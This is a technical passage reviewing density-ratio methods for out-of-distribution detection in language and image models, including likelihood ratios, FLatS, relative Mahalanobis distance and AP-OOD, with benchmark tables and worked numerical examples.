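For text, many developers already have a suitable pair of models. A pretrained language model has learned from a vast and varied corpus, and fine-tuning adapts it to one domain, such as a bank's customer queries. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, use the parent as the reference:

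S(x) = p_pretrained(x) / p_fine-tuned(x)

A language model gives each token (a word or part of a word) a probability based on the tokens before it. The log of the score is therefore the sum of the token log-probabilities under the parent model minus the same sum under the fine-tuned model. Suppose one customer writes "Please cancel my lost debit card" and another asks "Who won?" The log-probabilities below are invented.

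| Token | Pretrained | Fine-tuned | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Please | −5.0 | −3.5 | −1.5 |
| cancel | −6.0 | −2.5 | −3.5 |
| my | −1.5 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| lost | −6.5 | −3.0 | −3.5 |
| debit | −5.0 | −2.0 | −3.0 |
| card | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.0 |
| **Total** | **−24.5** | **−12.0** | **−12.5** |
| Who | −4.0 | −5.0 | 1.0 |
| won | −3.0 | −4.5 | 1.5 |
| ? | −1.0 | −1.0 | 0.0 |
| **Total** | **−8.0** | **−10.5** | **2.5** |

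The fine-tuned model assigns the off-topic question a higher log-likelihood than the genuine request (−10.5 against −12.0) because the question is shorter. The log-ratio ranks them correctly, at 2.5 for the request and −12.5 for the question. Tokens that any English speaker could predict, such as "card" after "debit", contribute nothing to the ratio.

Length had this effect in the far-outlier tests, where the known data were long posts to internet newsgroups. With the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, plain likelihood had an AUROC of 0.8% on short sentences from film reviews, while the ratio scored 100.0%. A useful control would be to average the log-likelihood per token, which would remove much of the length effect without a second model. An earlier method that used distances between a smaller pretrained model's features also reached 100.0%.

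The near-outlier tests are harder because known and unknown queries have similar lengths. ROSTD, like CLINC150, contains user requests that its makers marked as out of scope. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues held out the requests about weather and restaurants from SNIPS, a set of voice assistant commands. The last column is for a Mahalanobis distance that uses the intent labels, which the ratio does not need. All figures are percentages.

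| Dataset | AUROC, likelihood | AUROC, ratio | FPR95, likelihood | FPR95, ratio | FPR95, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD | 96.0 | 99.4 | 16.8 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| SNIPS | 91.2 | 99.3 | 39.1 | 2.9 | 12.0 |
| CLINC150 | 82.1 | 91.7 | 53.8 | 38.4 | 9.2 |

The ratio improves on likelihood every time, but on CLINC150, which has 150 intents, using the labels helps far more than dividing by the reference model. The baseline is also in doubt, because the paper's notation defines plain likelihood as the pretrained model's, whereas a detector based on p_in would use the fine-tuned model's. If the notation is accurate, part of the gain comes from fine-tuning rather than from the division.

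An earlier study found that this ratio performed worse than a rival method when both models were versions of the much smaller GPT-2. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues attribute the better results to scale. But going from 7 to 13 billion parameters brought no further gain on CLINC150, where AUROC was 91.5%.

The method assumes that outliers are ordinary human language. This assumption is most visible with spam, because spammers deliberately misspell words to get past filters. The first two columns of results below use a model fine-tuned only on legitimate messages. For the third, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues also fine-tuned the reference model, using spam. The figures are AUROC in per cent for the 7-billion-parameter model.

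| Messages | Likelihood | Ratio, pretrained reference | Ratio, reference fine-tuned on spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text messages | 96.0 | 86.6 | 100.0 |
| SpamAssassin emails | 96.4 | 96.0 | 99.8 |
| Enron emails | 72.1 | 99.1 | 99.9 |

Dividing by the pretrained reference model raises FPR95 from 8.8% to 48.7% on text messages and from 9.6% to 29.6% on the SpamAssassin emails. Both datasets differ from ordinary language. The emails, for example, contain a lot of header data in a fixed format.

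The ratio also fails on short questions. MetaMath is a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned to solve mathematical problems. With problems from the MATH collection as the known data, the ratio for the question alone had an AUROC of 21.4% on reading-comprehension questions and 13.0% on yes-or-no questions. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues therefore let MetaMath answer each question and compute the ratio for the answer given the question. MetaMath tends to answer off-topic questions with pointless arithmetic or repeated sentences. Scoring the answers raised the AUROC to 73.9% and 75.1%, respectively.

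But for a model fine-tuned on legal text, the same score fell to 39.2% and 13.1%, and the ratio for the answer alone did best, at 90.8% and 88.8%. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues recommend the answer-only ratio as consistently better than chance, though their appendix includes an exception, at 49.6%, and it was not the best choice on the mathematical problems. A developer would need some off-topic questions to find out which version to use.

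### Near outliers and the one-step estimator

The newest work, the one-step path estimator of Chen and colleagues, learns the ratio directly from samples, without computing either likelihood. It uses web images as proxies for outliers, so it makes much the same assumption about outliers as Schirrmeister and colleagues do.

On near outliers, it reached an AUROC of 86% with CIFAR-10 as the known data and 61% with CIFAR-100. The near outliers were the other CIFAR dataset and TinyImageNet. On the same benchmark, the nearest-neighbour distance in Järve and colleagues' comparison reached 90.6% and 80.2%. That score benefits from class labels but uses no outliers.

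The main advance is speed. Scoring took about 37 seconds on one graphics processor, compared with about 285 seconds for D³RE, an earlier path method that was almost as accurate, at 85% and 61%. DRE-∞, another path method, was as slow as D³RE and much less accurate, at 59% and 51%. All three methods were trained on the same web images, so the choice of estimator can matter as much as the choice of outlier data.

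### Cancelled nuisance or a better model of outliers

Let the log-density of each model be the sum of a nuisance part n, which covers things like smoothness, length and common grammar, and a content part c. The score is then

log p_ref(x) − log p_in(x) = [n_ref(x) − n_in(x)] + [c_ref(x) − c_in(x)]

Cancellation needs only the first bracket to stay constant. A reference that describes the outliers also contributes through c_ref.

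Cancelling the nuisance part of the likelihood can produce large gains even when the reference model contributes no information about outliers. Suppose the nuisance and content parts of the log-likelihood are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 300 and 30 bits across images, and that outliers score 60 bits lower on content on average. Likelihood then has an AUROC of 56%, because the nuisance variation is much larger than this difference. If outliers are also plainer, so that the nuisance part gives them 400 extra bits, AUROC drops to 21%. Removing the nuisance part raises it to 92% in both cases.

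On house numbers, this is probably the whole explanation. References trained without outliers, such as the one trained on damaged photographs, do about as well as a reference trained on web images (93% against 94%). The failure of the mismatched PixelCNN++ also supports this explanation. Schirrmeister and colleagues also got good results without a reference by using only the part of Glow's likelihood from its last stage, which encodes the object's overall shape.

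The choice of reference matters more for near outliers. In the class ratio experiments, replacing cropped training images with web images hardly changed the AUROC on house numbers but raised it on CIFAR-100 by 31 points. The spam results are stronger evidence, because only the reference changes and the in-distribution model stays the same. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, attributes the success of the language-model ratio to the parent model's prior knowledge about outliers, but the tests on long newsgroup posts can't support that explanation, because cancelling the effect of length would be enough to produce those results.

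One could separate the two explanations with a banking chatbot. Keep the fine-tuned model fixed and prepare four references from the same pretrained parent:

- one fine-tuned on the bank's own queries, with the words that identify the intent replaced at random
- the parent itself, unchanged
- one fine-tuned on queries to other companies' chatbots
- one fine-tuned on real unsupported queries, kept apart from the test set

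The first reference preserves length and style but contains no outliers. If it detects unsupported queries as well as the others do, cancellation explains the gain. If detection improves down the list, the content of the reference matters, and the size of the improvement measures the value of better outlier data.

A second test would hold the reference's training data fixed and change its architecture. If the ratio works because the reference describes outliers, the reference that gives real outliers the higher likelihood should detect them better, even when its architecture differs from the in-distribution model's. The reference with the matching architecture should do better if the ratio works through cancellation. Schirrmeister and colleagues' swap of Glow for PixelCNN++ comes close to this test. The spam experiment compares two of the four references in the first test, though the spam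 used to train its reference came from the same collections as the test messages.

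## Whether adding an outlier density term improves existing detectors

A developer who already has a detector based on feature distances can estimate a density ratio without two generative models. The detector's score serves as the estimate of p_in, and a second term, computed from proxy outliers, estimates p_out. Lin and Gu built FLatS this way, and it lowered FPR95 on all four text collections they tried. The gain may come from information about outliers, as they argue, but a second term can also help by correcting a poor estimate of p_in.

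### A second distance, to Wikipedia

FLatS extends the nearest-neighbour score. Lin and Gu fine-tune RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, to classify the known queries. They then compute features for those queries and for text from Wikipedia, and scale every feature vector to length one. For a new query, they measure the distance d_in to the tenth-nearest training feature and the distance d_wiki to the tenth-nearest Wikipedia feature. The score is

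S_FLatS(x) = d_in(x) − α · d_wiki(x),  α = 0.5

Suppose a question about football is 0.8 from the bank's training queries and 0.6 from Wikipedia, while a clumsily worded request for a balance is 0.8 from the training queries and 1.2 from Wikipedia. Using only the neighbour distance to the training queries, both score 0.8. FLatS subtracts half the distance to Wikipedia, so the football question scores 0.5 and the genuine request scores 0.2, since the request is also far from Wikipedia.

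The table gives FPR95 in per cent, averaged over five training runs.

| Collection | Mahalanobis distance | Nearest neighbour | FLatS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | 12.26 | 13.50 | 9.90 |
| ROSTD | 1.06 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| Banking77 | 41.54 | 42.04 | 40.02 |
| Snips | 13.82 | 13.38 | 9.62 |
| Average | 17.17 | 17.41 | 14.94 |

The paper's text misstates the two baseline averages as 17.41% and 17.71%, which makes the improvement look slightly larger than it is. The gains still exceed the variation between training runs on every collection, but FPR95 falls by more than a quarter on CLINC150 and Snips and by only a twentieth on Banking77, where the outliers are other banking queries. The Snips test set has only 513 known queries and 187 outliers, so its gain amounts to about 19 known queries or 7 outliers, depending on which definition of FPR95 Lin and Gu used.

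Lin and Gu chose the weight of 0.5 from five values between 0.1 and 2, but they do not say which data they used to choose it. If they used the test outliers, the comparison favours FLatS, because a weight of 0.1 leaves the baseline almost unchanged, so the best of the five could hardly do much worse than the baseline. However, they use the same weight for all four collections, which leaves less room for tuning than four separate weights would.

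Lin and Gu also present FLatS as a general addition to other detectors. They replaced d_in with each of the other baseline scores, including the maximum softmax probability and the energy score, and kept the Wikipedia term. FPR95 fell for every baseline, but they ran this test only on CLINC150. They also don't explain how they made the baseline scores comparable, though the scales are very different: a softmax probability is at most 1, while a squared Mahalanobis distance can be in the hundreds. In another test on CLINC150, estimating p_out with either the Mahalanobis or the neighbour distance worked better than assuming uniform outliers.

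None of these tests shows why the Wikipedia term helps. In the invented example, it helps mainly by lowering the score of an oddly worded banking query, much as dividing by a reference model cancels the effect of length or smoothness. A useful control would replace Wikipedia with text that shares the style of the known queries but contains no plausible outliers.

### Why feature distances estimate the in-distribution density

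The theoretical case for FLatS depends on reading both distances as density estimates. For the Mahalanobis distance this takes one step. If the features z of class c follow a Gaussian with mean μ_c and a covariance Σ shared by all classes, then

log p(z | c) = −½ (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c) + constant

The squared distance to the nearest class mean is therefore −2 times the log-density of the best-fitting class, plus a constant. As the comparison with GEM showed, using only the nearest class instead of all of them makes little difference.

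The neighbour distance estimates density by counting. Feature vectors of length one lie on the surface of a sphere, which has m − 1 dimensions if the vectors have m entries. A small ball of radius d on that surface has a volume of V · d^(m−1), where V is a constant. If d is the distance to the k-th nearest of n training features, the ball contains a share k/n of the data. Dividing the share by the volume gives

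p_in(z) ≈ k / (n · V · d^(m−1))

so the distance d is proportional to p_in(z)^(−1/(m−1)). A larger distance means a lower density, and ranking inputs by d is the same as ranking them by the estimated rarity.

The estimate assumes that the density barely changes inside the ball, so the ball must be small, which requires a lot of data. RoBERTa's features have 768 entries, and if the data filled all 767 dimensions of the sphere, halving the neighbour distance would take 2⁷⁶⁷ times as many queries. Real features cluster in far fewer dimensions, so the estimate is better than in that case, but the exponent in the formula is then smaller and unknown.

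### A difference of distances is not a log-ratio

For a single distance, the exponent doesn't matter, since any positive exponent gives the same ranking. It matters once a detector combines two distances. Taking logarithms of the estimate above for the training data and for Wikipedia, and subtracting, gives

log [p_out(x)/p_in(x)] ≈ (m − 1) · [log d_in(x) − log d_wiki(x)] + constant

The density ratio therefore ranks inputs by the quotient d_in/d_wiki. FLatS ranks them by a weighted difference, and the two rankings can disagree:

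| Input | d_in | d_wiki | FLatS score | Quotient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.67 |
| B | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.60 |

FLatS ranks B as more outlier-like, while the density estimates from which Lin and Gu justify it rank A as more outlier-like.

The gap arises because Lin and Gu use the distance as the energy, which amounts to assuming p_in(x) = exp(−d_in(x))/Z. Unit vectors are at most 2 apart, so under this assumption no input can have more than e² (about 7.4) times the density of another. Under the counting estimate with m = 768, a 1% increase in distance divides the density by about 2,000. Both assumptions give the same ranking when a detector uses only one distance, so the inconsistency is easy to miss.

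The difference can still be a fair approximation. If d_in stays close to a typical value a, and d_wiki to a typical value b, then the logarithms are nearly straight lines and

log d_in − log d_wiki ≈ d_in/a − d_wiki/b + constant

Multiplying by a gives d_in − (a/b) · d_wiki, which is the FLatS formula with α = a/b. A weight of 0.5 suits data that is typically twice as far from Wikipedia as from the training set. The difference and the quotient also give the same decisions at one threshold, because d_in − 0.5 · d_wiki is above zero exactly when d_in / d_wiki is above 0.5. But a good detector needs d_in to differ a lot between known queries and outliers, and the approximation gets worse as that difference grows.

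FLatS already computes both distances, so using their quotient instead of their difference would take no extra computation, but Lin and Gu report no such test. Their results are evidence that closeness to Wikipedia is a useful signal on these collections, but weaker evidence for the Neyman–Pearson argument, because the score they tested is not the ratio that the argument recommends.

### Relative Mahalanobis distance without any outliers

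With Gaussians this difficulty does not arise, because the squared distance is already a log-density up to a constant and a factor of −2. Subtracting two squared distances with equal weights therefore gives a proper log-ratio, and no weight needs tuning. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021) proposed this for classifiers and called it the relative Mahalanobis distance:

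S_rel(x) = S_Maha(x) − (z − μ_0)ᵀ Σ_0⁻¹ (z − μ_0)

The second term is the distance to a background Gaussian with mean μ_0 and covariance Σ_0. In the classifier version, the developer fits this Gaussian to the same training data, ignoring the class labels, so the method uses no outliers.

To see what the subtraction does, suppose two equally common classes have means at (3, 0) and (−3, 0), with a variance of 1 in each direction around each mean. The background Gaussian then has its mean at the origin and a variance of 10 along the first axis and 1 along the second.

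| Input | Mahalanobis distance | Background distance | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 9 | 9.9 | −0.9 |
| (0, 0) | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| (3, 30) | 900 | 900.9 | −0.9 |

The first input clearly belongs to one class but is unusual in a way unrelated to class, like a photograph of a dog in poor light. The second lies halfway between the classes, as a near outlier might. The Mahalanobis distance cannot separate these two inputs, but the relative distance separates them easily because anything that varies equally within and between classes cancels. This cancellation is a drawback for the third input, which is extremely far from all the training data but only along the second axis, so its relative distance is the same as the first input's.

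Bitterwolf and colleagues ran an independent test on ImageNet. They found that the usual outlier sets contain objects from ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so they assembled NINCO, 5,879 images in 64 other classes, and checked by hand that no image contains such an object. They measured FPR95 for each outlier class and averaged the results. The table shows these averages, in per cent, for five of their 26 networks. ImageNet-21K is a larger collection with about 21,000 classes.

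| Network | Pretrained on | Softmax | Mahalanobis | Relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B (transformer) | ImageNet-21K | 51.9 | 27.5 | 31.2 |
| ViT-B (transformer) | – | 69.5 | 60.0 | 57.1 |
| ConvNeXt-B (convolutional) | ImageNet-21K | 47.2 | 49.6 | 42.4 |
| ConvNeXt-B (convolutional) | – | 64.7 | 65.8 | 60.6 |
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | – | 72.4 | 85.9 | 69.5 |

The relative version had a lower FPR95 than the plain distance on 24 of the 26 networks, and the average fell from 61.2% to 54.7%. The two exceptions are transformers pretrained on ImageNet-21K. With the plain distance, both do better than the other 24 networks do with any score tested. The largest gains, of 16 to 19 points, came on networks where the plain distance accepted more than 80% of outliers. The relative version also beat the maximum softmax probability on 22 networks, compared with 15 for the plain distance.

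This pattern suggests that the background term repairs a bad estimate of p_in but adds little to a good one. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) attribute the bad estimates to strong variation in the lengths of the feature vectors, which violates the assumption of Gaussian classes with a shared covariance. Scaling the vectors to length one before fitting the Gaussians consistently improved Mahalanobis-based detection across 44 models. Correcting p_in alone can therefore also produce large gains, so anyone claiming a benefit from a second density should use the corrected distance as the baseline.

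Neither the plain nor the relative distance reliably rejects trivially easy outliers. Bitterwolf and colleagues also tested detectors on 17 kinds of synthetic image, such as solid black, white or grey ones, and counted a test as failed if the detector accepted more than 10% of the images of that kind. Each distance failed several of these tests on at least 21 of the 26 networks.

### Web text as the background

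The background term can describe outliers if the developer fits it to other data. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, did this for language models that summarise or translate text. These tasks have no classes, so they averaged the features of all the tokens in each input and fitted one Gaussian to the averages for the known data. They fitted the background Gaussian to a large sample of web text, using C4 (general English) for summarisation and ParaCrawl (translated sentences) for translation. Half the difference between an input's squared distances to the two Gaussians then estimates the log density ratio, with web text as the proxy for outliers.

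This method came a year before FLatS, although Lin and Gu describe FLatS as the first feature-based score to follow the likelihood ratio.

Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026), in *AP-OOD*, repeated the comparison with their own training runs. The known data are BBC news articles for summarisation and a standard set of English–French sentence pairs for translation. The table gives AUROC in per cent for the input-text features, first for the plain Mahalanobis distance and then for the relative one.

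| Outliers | Ren, plain | Ren, relative | Hofmann, plain | Hofmann, relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 65.1 | 82.8 | 69.0 | 81.4 |
| Articles from 38 publishers | 79.9 | 93.0 | 86.4 | 91.7 |
| News sentences from 2014 | 53.4 | 79.8 | 49.1 | 84.8 |
| Koran | 73.7 | 95.7 | 74.5 | 96.2 |
| Computing texts | 82.8 | 95.9 | 93.3 | 88.2 |
| Medical texts | 70.4 | 84.0 | 78.6 | 67.2 |
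| Legal texts | 51.1 | 38.9 | 60.5 | 30.1 |

In both studies, the background term raised AUROC on nine of the twelve outlier sets they share and lowered it on one, legal texts. On the other two, computing and medical texts, Ren and colleagues found clear gains and Hofmann and colleagues found losses. Both used ParaCrawl as the background but trained their translation models differently, so the benefit can depend on the model even when the background data is the same.

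Part of the gain is therefore well replicated, and information about outliers plausibly contributes here, because the background contains many kinds of text. But the plain distance is also a weak baseline. On one near set, articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, Ren and colleagues' nearest-neighbour baseline reached 88.7% without any outlier term, compared with 82.8% for the relative distance. On the other near set, articles from 38 publishers, the relative distance did better, reaching 93.0% compared with 74.3% for the nearest-neighbour baseline.

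The low AUROC on the legal texts does little harm, because an operator who wants good translations should accept these texts. Their translations received the best automatic quality score of any set, 0.78, compared with 0.67 for held-out in-distribution sentences. Almost half of the distinct words in the legal texts (48.8%) also occur in the training data, the highest share of any test set.

### The same proxies in a discriminator

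If a developer has proxy outliers, two Gaussians are only one way to use them. Ren and colleagues also trained a logistic regression to tell the features of known text from those of web text, and used its output before the final squashing function as the score. They show how the two methods are related. The log-ratio of two Gaussians contains the term

½ zᵀ (Σ_in⁻¹ − Σ_0⁻¹) z

which vanishes if the covariances are equal. What remains is linear in z, and logistic regression fits exactly this kind of function. The relative distance can thus represent more complicated boundaries, but the regression chooses its weights to separate the two groups directly.

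The regression did much better on the CNN and Daily Mail articles, with an AUROC of 99.7% against 82.8%. Hofmann and colleagues found a similar advantage, and the table gives their average FPR95 in per cent. The summarisation models used 10,000 web texts as proxies, and the translation models used 100,000.

| Method | Fitted to proxies | Summarisation, input text | Summarisation, generated text | Translation, input text |
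|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | No | 39.7 | 41.5 | 80.5 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | Yes | 22.8 | 8.7 | 59.1 |
| Logistic regression | Yes | 1.0 | 1.9 | 55.3 |
| AP-OOD | No | 4.7 | 16.3 | 75.3 |
| AP-OOD | Yes | 0.1 | 0.7 | 49.4 |

The background Gaussian lowers the average FPR95 in all three settings, but on summarisation the regression lowers it far more with the same proxies. Outlier data can therefore improve a detector even when modelling their density explicitly is a poor way to use them.

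The relative distance also needs more proxies. A covariance matrix for features with m entries can be inverted only if it is estimated from more than m examples, so Hofmann and colleagues tested the relative distance only with 1,024 or more proxies. On informal forum posts and dialogues, which are very different from BBC news, every other method that used outliers came close to perfect detection with as few as eight proxies.

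### A better p_in instead

Hofmann and colleagues base their method, AP-OOD, on an objection to averaging the tokens. In their example, each token has two features. A known sentence has one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while an outlier has one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). Both kinds of sentence average to about (0, 0), and their averages follow the same distribution. An outlier density estimated from these averages cannot help, because even the exact density ratio would be 1 everywhere.

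AP-OOD learns several directions in feature space. For each direction, it averages the tokens, giving more weight to those that match the direction. It then compares each average with the corresponding average over the training corpus, squares the differences and adds them up. If all tokens have equal weight and there are as many directions as features, the result is the ordinary Mahalanobis distance.

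The same method can learn from proxies. Hofmann and colleagues then set the probability that an input is in-distribution to exp(−D²), where D² is the sum of squared differences, and train it with the usual cross-entropy loss. By the earlier result for discriminators, the best possible D² satisfies

exp(−D²) = 1/[1 + c · r(x)],  so  D² = log[1 + c · r(x)]

where r(x) is the density ratio for the proxies and c depends on their share and weight in training. The distance starts out as a measure of unfamiliarity and turns into an increasing function of the ratio once proxies are available.

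This makes it possible to compare the benefits of better features and outlier data. For the summarisation model's input text, better token pooling lowers FPR95 from 39.7% to 4.7%, whereas adding a background Gaussian to the averaged features lowers it only to 22.8%. For generated summaries and for translation, the background Gaussian helps more than better pooling. AP-OOD with proxies has the lowest average in every column, so combining the two improvements works better than either alone. However, even the version without proxies relies on some outlier data, because Hofmann and colleagues used web text to choose its settings.

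Detection also got worse on some datasets, which the averages don't show. In translation, proxies raised AP-OOD's FPR95 from 61.6% to 79.8% on medical texts and from 89.2% to 95.9% on legal texts. The relative Mahalanobis distance had a higher FPR95 than the plain one on the same two sets, by 12.3 and 6.2 points. Since both methods did worse, the proxies are a more likely cause than the form of the score.

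### When the alternative is known

Hofmann and colleagues did not include FLatS in their comparison. *Class Incremental Learning via Likelihood Ratio Based Task Prediction* (Lin, Shao and colleagues, 2023), which has the same first author as FLatS, is the closest thing to a second test of its formula. It applies a similar score to a problem in which the outlier distribution is known.

In class-incremental learning, a system learns groups of classes, called tasks, one after another. One benchmark divides CIFAR-10 into five tasks of two classes each. At test time, the system must work out which task an image belongs to before choosing a class. For any one task, the images from all the other tasks are outliers. The system may store a few examples from each task, known as replay data. Replay data from the other tasks comes from the actual outlier distribution, so no proxy is needed.

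The method, TPL, scores an image for each task t. The score has the opposite sign to the others here, so a higher value means the image is more likely to belong to the task:

S_t(x) = α / D_t(x) + d_other(x)

D_t is the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class of the task, and d_other is the neighbour distance to the replay data of the other tasks. An image gets a high score if it is close to the task's own classes and far from the other tasks' replay data. TPL sets the weight α from the average of the first term on training data, whereas how Lin and Gu chose their weight is an open question.

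Lin and colleagues measured classification accuracy after the last task, averaged over five benchmarks:

| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Starting system | 63.41 |
| With the maximum logit | 68.69 |
| With the ratio score | 71.25 |
| With both | 76.21 |

The ratio score helps more than the maximum logit, and the combination is better still, so each contains information the other lacks. The score also adds a Mahalanobis distance, so the rise from 63.41% to 71.25% is not all due to the outlier term. But in a separate test, replacing the outlier term with a constant, which amounts to assuming a uniform alternative, lowered accuracy. The term also needs few examples. Halving the replay data, from 200 to 100 images for CIFAR-10 and from 2,000 to 1,000 for the other benchmarks, reduced the full method's accuracy only from 76.21% to 75.56%.

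This is the clearest case for an outlier term, but also the most favourable, because every test image belongs to one of the tasks and the system therefore has examples of every kind of input it receives. A bank's chatbot would be in the same position if every query concerned either banking or insurance and the bank had samples of both. The score adds the inverse of one distance to another distance, so it is again not an exact log-ratio. The result therefore supports using samples of the real alternative more than it supports any particular formula.

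### Whether pretrained features leave room for improvement

FLatS measures distances in the features of a fine-tuned model, and fine-tuning may create part of the problem that the Wikipedia term solves. In *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023) tested RoBERTa, the language model Lin and Gu use, without fine-tuning. They fitted the Mahalanobis distance to the features of the known data, with no outlier term. The table gives FPR95 in per cent.

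| Known data | Outliers | Fine-tuned | Pretrained only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | Sentence pairs for testing inference | 28.5 | 0.0 |
| Newsgroup posts | CLINC150 queries | 18.9 | 0.0 |
| Long film reviews | Short film reviews | 61.8 | 0.4 |
| Some news categories | Other news categories | 46.7 | 93.9 |

When the outliers come from a different collection, detection with pretrained features is already close to perfect, so an outlier density can improve almost nothing. Uppaal and colleagues found that detection of these outliers got worse as fine-tuning went on, with all three training losses they tried. They explain that the pretrained model keeps each domain in its own cluster, while fine-tuning splits the known domain into a cluster for each class, and outliers fall between them.

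The result is reversed when the outliers are new classes from the same source. The pretrained features barely separate the news categories, and fine-tuning halves FPR95, but only to 46.7%. Banking77 is a problem of this kind, and the Wikipedia term brought its smallest relative gain there. FLatS should therefore be compared with a detector that uses pretrained features for far outliers and fine-tuned features for near ones. If that detector did as well, the benefit on the easier collections would not require a model of the outliers.

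The ImageNet results also suggest that features matter more than the second density. Pretraining the ViT-B transformer on ImageNet-21K lowered its FPR95 with the plain Mahalanobis distance from 60.0% to 27.5%, a drop five times the average gain from the relative distance. The kind of pretraining also matters, since networks pretrained to match images with captions did much worse despite high accuracy. Pretraining on 21,000 classes exposes a network to many objects outside the known 1,000 classes, so it may indirectly teach the network about outliers. However, Bitterwolf and colleagues found that the pretrained networks did not gain substantially more on the outlier classes that ImageNet-21K contains than on the others.

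Near outliers are the remaining case where explicit information about outliers could help. Even the best detector in their study accepted 98% of photographs of the Galápagos fur seal, which it tended to confuse with the sea lion, one of the known classes. The same kind of network, when trained to recognise all the ImageNet-21K classes, labelled 92% of the photographs as fur seals, so they evidently contain enough information to tell the two animals apart. But the detector had no description of fur seals to compare them with. A background fitted to general web images might not supply one either, unless those images included enough seals and the features still distinguished them from sea lions.

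## What happens when the assumed outliers differ from the real ones

A developer who fits the outlier term to web images or Wikipedia text is assuming that the real outliers look like them. Let q be the density of the proxies. The detector then scores inputs by q(x)/p_in(x), and

log [q(x)/p_in(x)] = log [p_out(x)/p_in(x)] − log [p_out(x)/q(x)]

The last term is the proxy error. If it is the same for every input, the ranking does not change. Suppose input A's true log-ratio is higher than input B's by g. The proxy reverses their order exactly when the error at A exceeds the error at B by more than g. This typically happens when real outliers are common around A but proxies are rare there.

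Leaving out the outlier density term is the same as treating p_out as a constant, so including an estimate q helps only if the score then ranks inputs more accurately than it would with a constant.

### Proxies on the wrong side of the data

Let the known data follow N(0, 1), the real outliers N(3, 1) and the proxy outliers N(−3, 1). The true log-ratio of outlier density to known density is 3x − 4.5, while the log-ratio computed with the proxies is −3x − 4.5. The error, 6x, grows twice as fast as the true log-ratio, so the proxy log-ratio ranks every pair of distinct inputs in the wrong order.

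| Score | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| True density ratio | 98.3% | 8.8% |
| Low in-distribution density | 96.7% | 14.9% |
| Proxy ratio | 1.7% | 100.0% |

Knowing the outliers exactly raises the density score's AUROC by 1.6 points, while assuming the wrong ones lowers it by 95 points. The gain is this small only because density already works well here. In the earlier example of a narrow spike of outliers, density alone was nearly useless and the gain was large.

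The proxies don't have to be accurate. If they follow N(m, 1), their log-ratio is mx − m²/2, which ranks inputs correctly for every positive m, so proxies centred at 1 or at 10 would work as well as the real outliers. A broad proxy is safer but less useful. If half the proxies come from N(−3, 1) and half from N(3, 1), the ratio is proportional to e^(3x) + e^(−3x). This rises with distance from zero, so it ranks inputs exactly as the density score does.

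Giving log q(x) a small weight also limits the damage. If the detector adds α log q(x) to −log p_in(x), completing the square shows that it ranks inputs by their distance from 3α/(1 − α). With α = 0.1, this point is 0.33, and AUROC falls only to 93.5%. With α = 0.5, the point is 3, the centre of the real outliers, and AUROC is 3.3%.

### OpenImages as the proxy

Bitterwolf and colleagues ran a careful test of this problem on images. They took their assumed outliers from OpenImages, a collection of almost nine million web photographs, shrunk to the size of CIFAR images. They trained every network with the same architecture, schedule and image augmentation, except that they fine-tuned the energy model from a plain classifier and took the Mahalanobis networks from Lee and colleagues.

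The table gives FPR95 as a percentage. The means cover house numbers, classrooms, two kinds of noise, small web images and the other CIFAR collection, plus faces when CIFAR-10 is the known data. s1 is the probability that an input is in-distribution rather than a proxy, s2 is that probability multiplied by the class confidence, and s3 is the similar score that outlier exposure implies.

| Method | CIFAR-10: mean | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100: mean | House numbers | CIFAR-10 |
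|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain classifier | 53.01 | 47.87 | 60.43 | 67.57 | 75.50 | 80.55 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 36.68 | 20.97 | 57.21 | 53.88 | 54.36 | 85.39 |
| Outlier-trained energy | 18.59 | 10.39 | 65.60 | 35.91 | 39.48 | 92.76 |
| Outlier exposure, s3 | 15.20 | 9.58 | 54.05 | 35.03 | 47.36 | 84.64 |
| Background class, s1 | 18.83 | 2.36 | 72.00 | 31.14 | 11.58 | 93.94 |
| Background class, s2 | 16.52 | 7.51 | 55.16 | 33.32 | 37.06 | 84.50 |
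| Shared discriminator, s1 | 19.56 | 4.65 | 77.50 | 31.86 | 10.77 | 95.25 |
| Shared discriminator and classifier, s2 | 16.00 | 8.56 | 58.80 | 33.01 | 37.30 | 82.71 |

Training with proxies cuts the mean FPR95 by more than half on CIFAR-10 and by almost as much on CIFAR-100, but nearly all of the gain comes from far outliers. With CIFAR-10 as the known data, the three methods that score by s1, or by an energy with the same ideal ranking, accept more CIFAR-100 images than the plain classifier. With CIFAR-100 as the known data and CIFAR-10 as the outliers, every method trained on proxies does worse than the plain classifier. The shared discriminator accepts 95.25% of the CIFAR-10 images, about as many as random scoring would accept.

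The increases are too large to come from chance differences between training runs. Over five runs with CIFAR-10 as the known data, the shared discriminator accepted 77.2% of CIFAR-100 images on average, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. AUROC on the same outliers also fell, from 89.6% for the plain classifier to 76.9% for energy and 68.3% for the discriminator, while outlier exposure reached 90.0%.

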